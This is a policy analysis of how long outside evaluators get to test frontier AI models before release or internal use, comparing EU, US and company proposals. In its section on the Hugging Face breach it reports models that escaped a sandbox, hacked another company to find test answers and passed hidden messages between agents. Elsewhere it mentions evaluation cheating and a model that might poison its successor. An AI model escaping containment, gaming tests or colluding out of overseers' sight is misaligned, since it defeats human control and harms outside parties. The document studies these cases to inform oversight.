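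Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which came into force eight days later, governs how the Commission gets access to a model for its own evaluation, appoints independent experts, and conducts proceedings that can end in a fine.

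These powers enforce the Act, but the 20-business-day period appears only in the voluntary code. If a signatory gave outside evaluators a week, the Commission could ask why that was adequate for the risk and the method, but it could not fine the company just for allowing less than 20 business days. A company that hadn't signed could defend a shorter period even more easily.

The Commission may also learn about a short testing window too late to prevent it. Signatories have to send its AI Office a report on each model, including a description of the access and resources they gave outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must justify the decision to release and explain how any outside evaluation informed it. It can leave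 out the evaluators' access and resources, so those details could arrive three weeks after the launch.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also set out the minimum conditions they need for independent evaluation in AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio and RAND. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.

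Under AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, an independent evaluation is credible only if evaluators have "sufficient time for thorough assessment", enough access to the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over their methods and how they present their results. The standard is worth taking seriously because the people behind it do this work and know where it goes wrong. But they also have an interest in getting more time, so the standard is better evidence of what evaluators want than of how many extra dangers they would find with more time.

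### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turn the EU code's general language into three access levels. Each combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of information and a testing period:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box: questions and answers, with visible reasoning | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
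| 2 | Grey-box: some internal data, and retraining on chosen examples | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | White-box: full view of the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

Even a minor update gets four working weeks, the same as a model with a significant jump in ability. Charnock and colleagues take this figure from the code, so their agreement with it is not independent support. In one passage they also write that the code "requires" at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the code's wording.

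Their account of the lowest level is also not entirely consistent. They say evaluators at that level have too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet the level comes with at least 20 business days, which they say elsewhere makes this work possible. They also don't show that anything changes between three weeks and four. Their case for setting the minimum at 20 business days seems to rest mostly on the EU having already done so.

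Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period takes up more time for the developer's staff, who have to supervise the evaluation, and may delay the release. They suggest that a developer appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators, as companies in other industries do. That would ease the burden on staff but wouldn't shorten any delay.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026 and written mainly for the US government, would require outside evaluation but set no fixed period for it. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to "regularly engage" at least one qualified independent evaluator.

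The evaluator would examine the models and safeguards and publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. Developers would issue these reports at least every six months, and a system card for each significantly more capable release. The framework does not require an outside review for each launch, so a developer might satisfy it with an evaluation that began after a model was public.

Anthropic offers policymakers several ways to block or deter unsafe models. In one of them, a government agency would look for four kinds of violation, including that the evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access" for a high-integrity evaluation. The agency could then seek remedies, including a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixed the problem. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court to obtain these remedies.

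This would give evaluators an authority to complain to, which most of them now lack. But "sufficient" doesn't specify a length of time, so the agency would have to argue about each case after the evaluation had taken place. If a developer planning a launch offered an evaluator two weeks, neither could be sure whether that was enough.

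## The case against a fixed minimum: negotiated windows and time limits on review

Anthropic's framework calls for "sufficient" testing time without specifying a length. Many people in the industry prefer to leave it unspecified because they think no single length suits every model and that the developer and the evaluator should agree on one each time. Others worry that a government review might never finish, and want the law to set a date after which the developer may launch. OpenAI is linked to both positions, as a founding member of the industry body that defends case-by-case timing and the company behind the most detailed proposal for a deadline.

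### Length that follows the risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's member companies use outside assessors. It says developers bring assessors in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". These depend on the model, how the developer will deploy it, the assessor's qualifications and the risk, and the report doesn't specify a number of days.

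One reason is that outside assessment covers several kinds of work, which take different amounts of time and belong at different stages:

| Kind of work | What the assessor does | What the forum says about time |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Runs the developer's tests again | Ranges from a few worrying results to a whole test suite, which takes substantial time |
| Methodology review | Checks whether the tests measure what they claim to | Most valuable early, while the developer can still change the tests |
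| Holistic review | Checks the reasoning from test results to the safety conclusion | Often the last stage; works best with time for thorough analysis and rounds of feedback |
| Open-ended assessment | Applies its own tests | Often substantial, particularly if the assessor has to develop new techniques |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to break the safeguards | Substantial for testing by hand |

A minimum of 20 business days would be far too long for an assessor who needs only three to replicate a few tests. It could also hurt an assessor who needs 40 to invent a test for sabotage, because the developer could refuse to allow more than 20 and argue that the legal minimum is enough.

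A fixed minimum that counts days from first access to the model would also give the developer no credit for earlier methodology review. The assessor mainly needs documents for this work, so the review can start before the developer has finished training the model. This early review may improve the tests more than an extra week at the end would.

The forum also wants the type of assessment to depend on how close a model is to a danger threshold. Confirming some of the developer's own results may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from independent testing. The forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work, and this approach would direct them to the models that most need outside assessment.

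The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the developer's own tests to judge how close the model is to having dangerous abilities. If those tests miss one, the model gets a lighter outside review, even though independent testing might have caught the mistake. A fixed minimum doesn't depend on the developer's judgement in this way.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

American legislators have mostly relied on disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes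 as the first such state requirement. None of the three appears to set a testing period before release, so a developer could pass an annual audit months after launching a model that outside evaluators had tested for three days.

The main bill before Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes a similar approach. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, with Lori Trahan as a co-sponsor. Its strictest rules cover developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how well it manages catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of models.

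The bill sets many deadlines:

- The assessor must report at least every six months.
- The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond, and the assessor then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate.
- If new information overturns an earlier finding, the assessor has seven days to file a supplementary report.
- If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

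None of these gives an assessor a set time with a model before launch. Suppose an assessor reports on 1 March and the developer launches a much stronger model on 1 May. The next regular report isn't due until 1 September, four months after the launch. The assessor may choose to report sooner, and the Commerce Department may order an extra assessment, but neither would delay the release. To stop the launch, the commerce secretary would have to issue an emergency order, which requires at least a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

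The bill would still give assessors more bargaining power. It requires developers to give them "timely access upon request" to systems and records, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. An assessor's report must also describe any material limit on the assessor's access. An assessor who heard about a launch two weeks ahead could therefore demand access to the model, though the bill doesn't define "timely."

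### Whether evaluators can bargain

A negotiated window will be long enough only if the evaluator can refuse a shorter one. Economists often model negotiations with a rule from the mathematician John Nash, under which two parties settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains compared with no deal.

Suppose a developer gains 4 units of value from the credibility of an outside report and loses 2 units for each week of delay. The evaluator's gain equals the number of weeks it gets, *t*. If the talks fail, the developer launches without the report and neither side gains anything. The agreed window maximizes the product of the two gains, *t* × (4 − 2*t*), so it is one week. More generally, if the developer gains *B* from the report and loses *c* for each week of delay, the agreed window is *B*/(2*c*) weeks.

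That formula does not include how dangerous the model is. A more dangerous model gets a longer window only if its developer also values an outside report more. Competition makes delay more expensive, so it shortens the window however dangerous the model is.

Now suppose the law forbids a launch without an outside evaluation, and that the developer would lose 8 if it couldn't launch. The product becomes *t* × (12 − 2*t*), which is highest at three weeks. In this example, the duty to engage an evaluator triples the window. This supports the case for negotiation, since it suggests that legislators could help evaluators without setting a fixed minimum. But the effect disappears if the developer can find another qualified evaluator who will accept one week.

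These numbers are invented, and real developers may also want a long test because their own safety staff ask for one. The evidence that testing time follows risk is mixed. METR had more time to test GPT-5 than o1-preview, but UK AISI and Apollo each had only three days with a later model.

Short windows don't by themselves show that bargaining failed, because an evaluator with tests ready may need only a few days. This may explain UK AISI's three days with Claude Opus 4.6. It doesn't explain Apollo's experience, because Apollo needed new experiments for Opus 4.6 and called its window with GPT-6 Astra limited. If evaluators got the time their tests required, one would expect Apollo to have had more in both cases. But Apollo may never have tried to bargain, perhaps because it expected to lose.

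### OpenAI's statutory timeline

When a government agency conducts a compulsory review, the developer can't launch until the agency finishes, so the agency is the one that can delay the release. The Institute for Security and Technology found the deemed-permission clause in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026.

The compulsory CAISI evaluation would cover only the most capable models and begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.

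Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model "without penalty" if CAISI missed the "defined statutory timeline" for lack of staff, hardware or anything else. OpenAI doesn't propose a number of days for that timeline.

If a developer has to wait for an evaluation with no deadline, an agency with no power to block a model can block it anyway by not finishing. Officials may also be slow because the public will blame them if a model they reviewed causes a disaster, but will rarely notice what it lost while a useful model was delayed. OpenAI also wants to protect "iterative deployment", in which a company releases models in steps and learns from how people use them. That is hard to do if the company has to wait an unknown time at each step.

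### An overloaded reviewer

Khan (2026) presents the Institute for Security and Technology's objection to this deadline in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, arguing that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest".

Suppose CAISI can evaluate one model at a time, each evaluation takes 15 business days, and the law allows 20. If one company submits a model, CAISI finishes with five days to spare. If three companies submit models on the same day, CAISI will have finished the first, spent five days on the second, and not started the third by day 20, when all three companies may launch. Releases do cluster like this. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them on 22 September 2026. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

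Khan suggests two remedies. Congress could fund CAISI to match its workload, or it could replace automatic permission with "a time-limited extension". In the example, a ten-business-day extension would let CAISI finish testing the second model on day 30, just in time, but CAISI still wouldn't have started the third by then. An extension helps with a short backlog but can't make up for a lasting shortage of staff. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. At that level, the main constraint would be the cost of hiring experts whom AI companies also want, rather than computing power.

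OpenAI's blueprint partly addresses the problem. It would delay the requirement until CAISI is ready, cover only the most capable models, and exempt new versions below a set threshold for re-evaluation. Those conditions would lighten the average workload, but CAISI could still get three models in one week or lose staff after the requirement took effect. In either case, the blueprint would still let developers launch when the deadline passed.

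Khan also objects that, even if CAISI met every deadline, a developer that disagreed with its findings could publish them and launch anyway. Only the developer's reputation and its liability for severe harm would then restrain it. Khan thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo. However, Khan accepts that not having a single government censor between a company and its release has real value. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, would let the government seek to block a model.

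### From "at least 90 days" to "up to 30"

The Trump administration's executive order also sets a time limit, but for a review that developers may decline. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, a draft of the order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the 90-day testing mandatory, but Axios describes the draft in more detail. Some in the industry reportedly wanted 14 days. The White House abandoned the planned order in May, and Trump signed a smaller one on 2 June.

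The White House order replaced the draft's voluntary minimum, "at least 90 days," with a maximum, "up to 30 days."

The draft's review period would have ended at public release, while the signed order's ends at the earlier release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If those partners get a model two weeks before the public, a full 30-day review would start 44 days before the public launch. The real cut could therefore be smaller than the drop from 90 to 30 days suggests.

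The order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after a classified benchmarking process. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had ordinary hacking skills. CAISI can still test such models under separate voluntary agreements. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that these agreements cover misuse and broader national security concerns as well as cybersecurity, and that officials are not blocking releases.

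In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or the review was too short to identify the risks.

### How voluntary the review is

The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but two events in June showed how much pressure the government could apply without it. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice. The company could not find a technical way to restrict access by nationality, so it had to shut the models down for everyone.

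Later that month, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from general release and gave it only to selected partners. OpenAI described this as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that OpenAI acted at the government's request and that officials approved access case by case. The public launch came in July, when OpenAI said it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to DW.

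Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the system amounts to soft compliance. In Ji's view, a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly criticised the arrangement as a "de facto licensing regime".

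If they are right, the government has far more bargaining power than METR or Apollo, at least over models with dangerous cyber capabilities. That strengthens the case for a cap, because a company that can lose its product in 90 minutes has good reason to want a limit on how long officials can hold it. But the 30-day period in the order doesn't guarantee such a limit. The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and it doesn't change the Commerce Department's other powers, so officials could review a model for 30 days and then restrict it the next day.

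The FRONTIER Act would deal with this more directly. The executive branch could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. An initial order would lapse within 45 days unless the commerce secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The act would give companies time limits they could enforce while giving the government a lawful way to stop a launch.

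### The unpublished August framework

Executive Order 14409 left the details to a framework that officials finished in early August. They went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. The order classifies the benchmarking process, but the framework itself is not classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

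The public details come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds that a mix of administration officials would run the review, rather than a single agency. Developers can still hand over a model for up to 30 days.

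Three of the reported terms affect how useful those days would be.

Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints. The findings should then apply to the model the public gets, but the company would have less time to retrain it after a serious warning.

Second, the reviewers would keep submitted models in high-security environments with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, a company that offers 30 days for review could lose up to 30 days of using its best model internally, which gives it a reason to offer fewer.

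Third, the framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download, even though testing before release matters most for these because nobody can recall downloaded copies. This leaves out the leading Chinese models, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what it contains. Smaller companies worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Officials may have good reason to hide the cyber benchmarks, since a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But they could publish the length of the review without creating that risk.

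Little has been made public about how the government has used the August framework since, and neither the government nor a developer appears to have published the length of any review under it. In September, the White House reportedly asked to test new Anthropic and OpenAI models before UK AISI did. The request suggests that some kind of federal review was under way, but doesn't show how long it took or whether it followed the August terms. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* on 30 September that six companies had signed a separate voluntary pact, focused on independent audits and internal controls.

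### Whether a time limit becomes the norm

A limit may become the expected length of a review, and people already describe the order's 30 days this way. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the order gives the government "a window of 30 days", and DW reported that developers can share models "30 days before their public release". Neither mentions that the order allows a shorter period.

Government testers would gain time if companies came to treat 30 days as the normal review length. CAISI had about a week with Claude Opus 4.6, so 30 days would be roughly four times as long. But there is no sign yet that companies see 30 days as normal, and the order allows a company in a hurry to offer only a week. Because review durations aren't published, outsiders can't tell whether companies are allowing 30 days or closer to a week.

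A time limit has a different effect when the review is compulsory. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer has to wait until CAISI finishes or the deadline passes. If the deadline is 30 days and CAISI needs 25, it gets all 25 even if the developer wanted to launch after five. A compulsory review with a deadline can therefore protect testing time much as a minimum period does, without making the developer wait once the reviewer has finished. Neither the executive order nor a negotiated window guarantees an evaluator that time.

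The guarantee would cover only CAISI, however. OpenAI would leave developers "free" to share models with private evaluators before or during the government's review, but would not require them to do so before a launch. A developer might then tell METR or Apollo that the government's tests were enough. The time CAISI gets would also depend on the deadline that Congress chooses. A deadline of ten business days would give it half of the EU code's 20.

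## The case for testing before internal use rather than before release

The EU code, OpenAI's blueprint and the White House order all time their reviews by the date a model is released outside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post that Axios quoted in July 2026 that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." On this view, a capable model with bad aims will already do damage during training or the company's own tests, so testing just before launch comes too late.

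METR had made a similar argument eighteen months earlier. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that even before a model is released, people inside the company could misuse it, it could act against its developer's wishes, and thieves could steal its stored weights. METR wanted developers to start testing earlier but agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms.

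Companies also use their newest models to help build the next ones. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to "poison its successor". If the model succeeded, evaluators who tested it just before its release might not find the problem until its successor had inherited it.

### The Hugging Face breach

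The main evidence for this view is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did so largely to cheat on the test by looking for the answers. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also found a way to leave each other messages and share what they discovered.

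The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no minimum review period before release would have covered it. The behaviour also started well before the breach. During training, an agent left the first message on 12 May, and another got unintended internet access on 26 May, about six weeks before the agents turned to Hugging Face.

One OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand the significance of these warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

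The breach is strong evidence that a model can do harm before release. It is much weaker evidence for a waiting period before internal use, because the models were in training and safety testing, which would continue during the wait, rather than doing ordinary work for the company. OpenAI had also given them weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure what they could do. Unless the test environment is secure, longer testing of this kind gives a model more chances to escape.

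Testing before release can also reveal warning signs of this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part in the breach. Fortune pointed out that this model's cheating had already kept METR from measuring it reliably. In its June note, METR identified the tendency to cheat that later helped cause an attack on another company, though it didn't predict such an attack.

### Wang's waiting period

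The most detailed proposal for a minimum period before internal use comes from Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets a waiting period of X calendar days. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints that it may want to use. For each one, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights.
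3. For the next X days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may also continue training it.
4. After X days, staff may use the checkpoint for other work.

Suppose X is 10, and a developer files one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 6 March. Staff can start using the first on 11 March and the second on 16 March. Training continues throughout, but the newest model staff can use is always at least ten days old.

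Wang considered making the next round of training wait as well, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to save fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would delay their work. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the pause, and applying them all at once afterward might produce a sudden jump in ability.

Wang's rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete the wait. This comparison would keep a company from avoiding the wait indefinitely through a series of small improvements. Suppose a "substantial" gain is more than five points on some scale, and a company produces three models in a row, each two points better than the one before. The third would have to wait, because it is six points above the last model that did. If the law compared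 each model with its immediate predecessor, none would have to wait. A minimum level of ability would exempt the many weaker models that pose little danger.

There is also an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has a new model that could counter it, the auditor can let the developer use that one checkpoint early, for that incident only. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

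Wang would let X grow because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies of a model work together, when it works on a task for a long time, or when it keeps memories between tasks. Ten calendar days contain only six to eight business days, well short of the EU code's 20. Ninety days would be more than three times as long as the code's period.

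Under the proposal, a developer initially decides whether its own model is covered, and Wang has not settled the penalty for getting this wrong. There could also be disputes over what counts as "safety testing". For example, Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software could count as safety testing or as the kind of internal use that the rule is meant to delay.

A harder problem is that the waiting period can pass without much testing. If X were 10 and a developer filed a new checkpoint every day, about ten checkpoints would be waiting at any time, and a small team could not study them all closely. The rule also doesn't guarantee outside evaluators access to any of them. In Wang's scenario, the developer does the testing, while the auditor records the fingerprint and can approve emergency use. To give METR or UK AISI time to test, the legislature would have to require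 developers to give them access.

### Waits meant to slow research

Two similar proposals are mainly intended to slow AI research. They would give evaluators more time only as a side effect.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds ever better AI without people. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the mechanism. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research and development. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, separate from its decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks.

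*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a much longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research and development only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group wants to slow the period in which AI speeds up its own progress, and to delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its bad aims on to its successor. Ideally, the group would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop these exemptions if companies could exploit them.

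| Proposal | What has to wait | How long | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Auditor records fingerprints and approves emergency use |
| Amodei | Use in AI research and development | 60 to 90 days | Embedded evaluators, under a separate principle |
| Anthropic's trial | Use in capabilities research | 14 days | Embedded evaluators, under a separate commitment |
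| AI Futures Project | Use in AI research and development | About nine months from the end of training | Auditors check how companies use their models |

None of these waits is a testing window reserved for outside evaluators, though evaluators who already had access could use the time.

Gould and Bostock object that the shorter waits would barely slow AI. Using the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is a serious problem for Amodei, who hoped slowing down might gain a year or two. But for someone who mainly wants time for testing, the estimates suggest that waiting would delay progress only slightly.

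### Checking what happens inside a company

A rule requiring testing before release is fairly easy to enforce because anyone can see when a company releases a model. But internal use happens on the company's own servers, and outsiders usually learn of it only if the company tells them.

Fingerprints solve part of this problem. Audrey Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system a company tested is the one it is using. With a fingerprint on file, an auditor could check whether it matches a model on the company's servers. But the auditor would need access to those servers and a way to find any models the company hadn't filed. A match would also show only that the weights were the same. The company could still have given the model new tools or removed a safeguard.

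The rules that cover only AI research also require auditors to check what staff are using the model for. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify this activity "with some iteration", and would give them wide access inside the companies. Wang's rule is simpler to check because it bans almost everything during the wait. If staff used a checkpoint during that time to write ordinary product code, an auditor would not have to decide whether the code counted as AI research.

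The Hugging Face breach shows how hard this checking could be even with good access. When OpenAI's security leaders dealt with the July incident, they didn't understand what the company's agents were doing. An auditor who relied on those leaders' reports would have missed what the agents were doing too.

### Access during training

Outside evaluators could also follow a model throughout its development. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals across a model's life, for example when it passes the previous best results during training, and again after release if the developer adds important tools or features.

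Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) divides the work during training into three kinds:

- **Checkpoint tests.** Evaluators can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on its checkpoints, or test the checkpoints themselves and follow up anything surprising.
- **Data inspections.** Evaluators examine the examples and tasks that the developer trains the model on, and how the training rewards its answers.
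- **Process reviews.** The developer records what went wrong during training and what it did in response, and shares that record with evaluators.

Testing this early may catch signs of scheming that a model shows partway through training and later hides. If a developer notices worrying passages in a model's reasoning and trains it on examples of more acceptable reasoning, the passages may disappear because the model's aims have improved, or because it has learned not to write such thoughts down. An evaluator can't easily tell which from the final model alone, but would have more evidence after seeing the earlier checkpoints and the developer's response. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Apollo also plans to do this work itself, so it would benefit if the idea spread.

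Training-run assessments happen during training, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases. The main obstacles are that evaluators would see some of a company's most valuable secrets, and that nobody yet knows the best way to test for scheming, even with full access. Apollo suggests starting with a fixed set of checkpoint tests that the developer runs itself, or with data from an old training run whose secrets matter less.

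Companies have begun to allow some of this. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November.

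Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, whereas it had three days with GPT-6 Astra. It will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether models have tried to do so during internal use. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It will be able to test checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did, and choose what to investigate.

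These arrangements have limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies don't let the findings affect their decisions.

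Apollo Research is right that tests of a final checkpoint could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it isn't clear that embedded evaluators would have prevented it either. When OpenAI later searched the training records for the behaviour behind the breach, it used monitors that it had improved with hindsight. Outsiders present in May would not have had those monitors. They might still have taken the first messages more seriously than OpenAI did, or pressed it to stop the tests after the alert in June.

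If evaluators follow a model through training, they need less time at the end. They will already have connected their software and adapted their tests, so they can spend the last weeks checking whether earlier findings still hold for the final version. If the developer is still changing the launch safeguards shortly before release, as with GPT-5.5, evaluators would also have to wait until then to test them.

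That saving applies only to evaluators who were involved from the start. OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A group that tests for biological risks, such as SecureBio, may still start only a week before launch.

### What release adds

Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for dangers that come from the model itself. It is weaker for misuse, because release gives the model to far more people, some of whom will want to do harm. A company can watch its own staff fairly closely, but it knows little about most of its customers. And if it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards.

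The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but argues that companies shouldn't do it unless they also slow development and internal use. A company can keep using an unreleased model to build its successor, so a longer wait before release may leave the public further behind. Governments and outside researchers would then have less warning of what AI can do, and a few people inside the company would have more power. An earlier model might also have determined a dangerous model's aims before the public got access to it.

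This objection to a minimum period is weaker when the period is short. The AI Futures Project's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released four months later. A minimum of 20 business days would add at most four weeks to such a gap, and nothing if the company already planned to wait longer than that. The objection is stronger against a minimum of 90 days, particularly if the developer can use the model internally throughout.

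### Running both waits

A law could require both waits and let them run at the same time. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and must wait ten days before internal use and at least 28 days before release. If both waits start that day, staff can use the model from 11 March and the public can have it from 29 March. If the second wait starts only when the first ends, release moves to 8 April. Running them together gives evaluators ten days when the model is used only for testing, then 18 more before release. The White House's August framework may do something similar, since it reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it.

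Making the internal wait longer than the wait before release would complicate the rules. If the internal wait lasted 90 days, the developer could release the model on 29 March but couldn't use it internally until 30 May, so the law would have to say whether staff could use the public version in the meantime. The AI Futures Project would welcome public release before internal use for models that can do most or all AI research by themselves, because it wants the public to have them before companies use them to build the next generation.

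Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Release and internal research use would then depend on the same date, which is much easier to check. Combined with a 28-day minimum review period before release, the rule would keep a new model out of both public use and internal research for at least those 28 days. But a company that needed the model for research would have another reason to release it quickly, even if it wasn't ready for the public.

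## How long a meaningful evaluation takes

The length of a waiting period, whether before internal use or before release, should depend on how long the testing takes. METR has published an unusually full account of one of its standard tests, which estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

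Evaluators spend the other days getting the model to work properly, restarting broken runs, and checking by hand whether the scores are real. More computing power speeds up some of this work but barely affects the rest.

### What the work consists of

| Work | What evaluators can do before they get the model | How much more computing power or staff helps |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting systems | Build most of the software | A little; errors tend to surface one after another |
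| Elicitation | Plan the methods | Somewhat; each round of changes depends on the last |
| Running existing tests | Nothing | A lot, until the longest single run sets the pace |
| Reading transcripts | Prepare search tools | A lot, though people still have to settle doubtful cases |
| Fixing faulty tasks | Fix the faults that earlier models exposed | Somewhat |
| Designing new experiments | Start early, if they foresee the problem | A little |
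| Studies with human participants | Design the study and recruit | More people can take part at once, but each still needs the full time |
| Quality checks | Draft the report and agree on the methods | A little |

Some of these steps have to happen in order. METR first tunes its harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the real test on a separate set. The AI Security Institute also separates its tasks this way, because an evaluator who tunes and tests on the same tasks may overestimate the model. The main runs therefore can't start until elicitation is finished, no matter how many computers are available.

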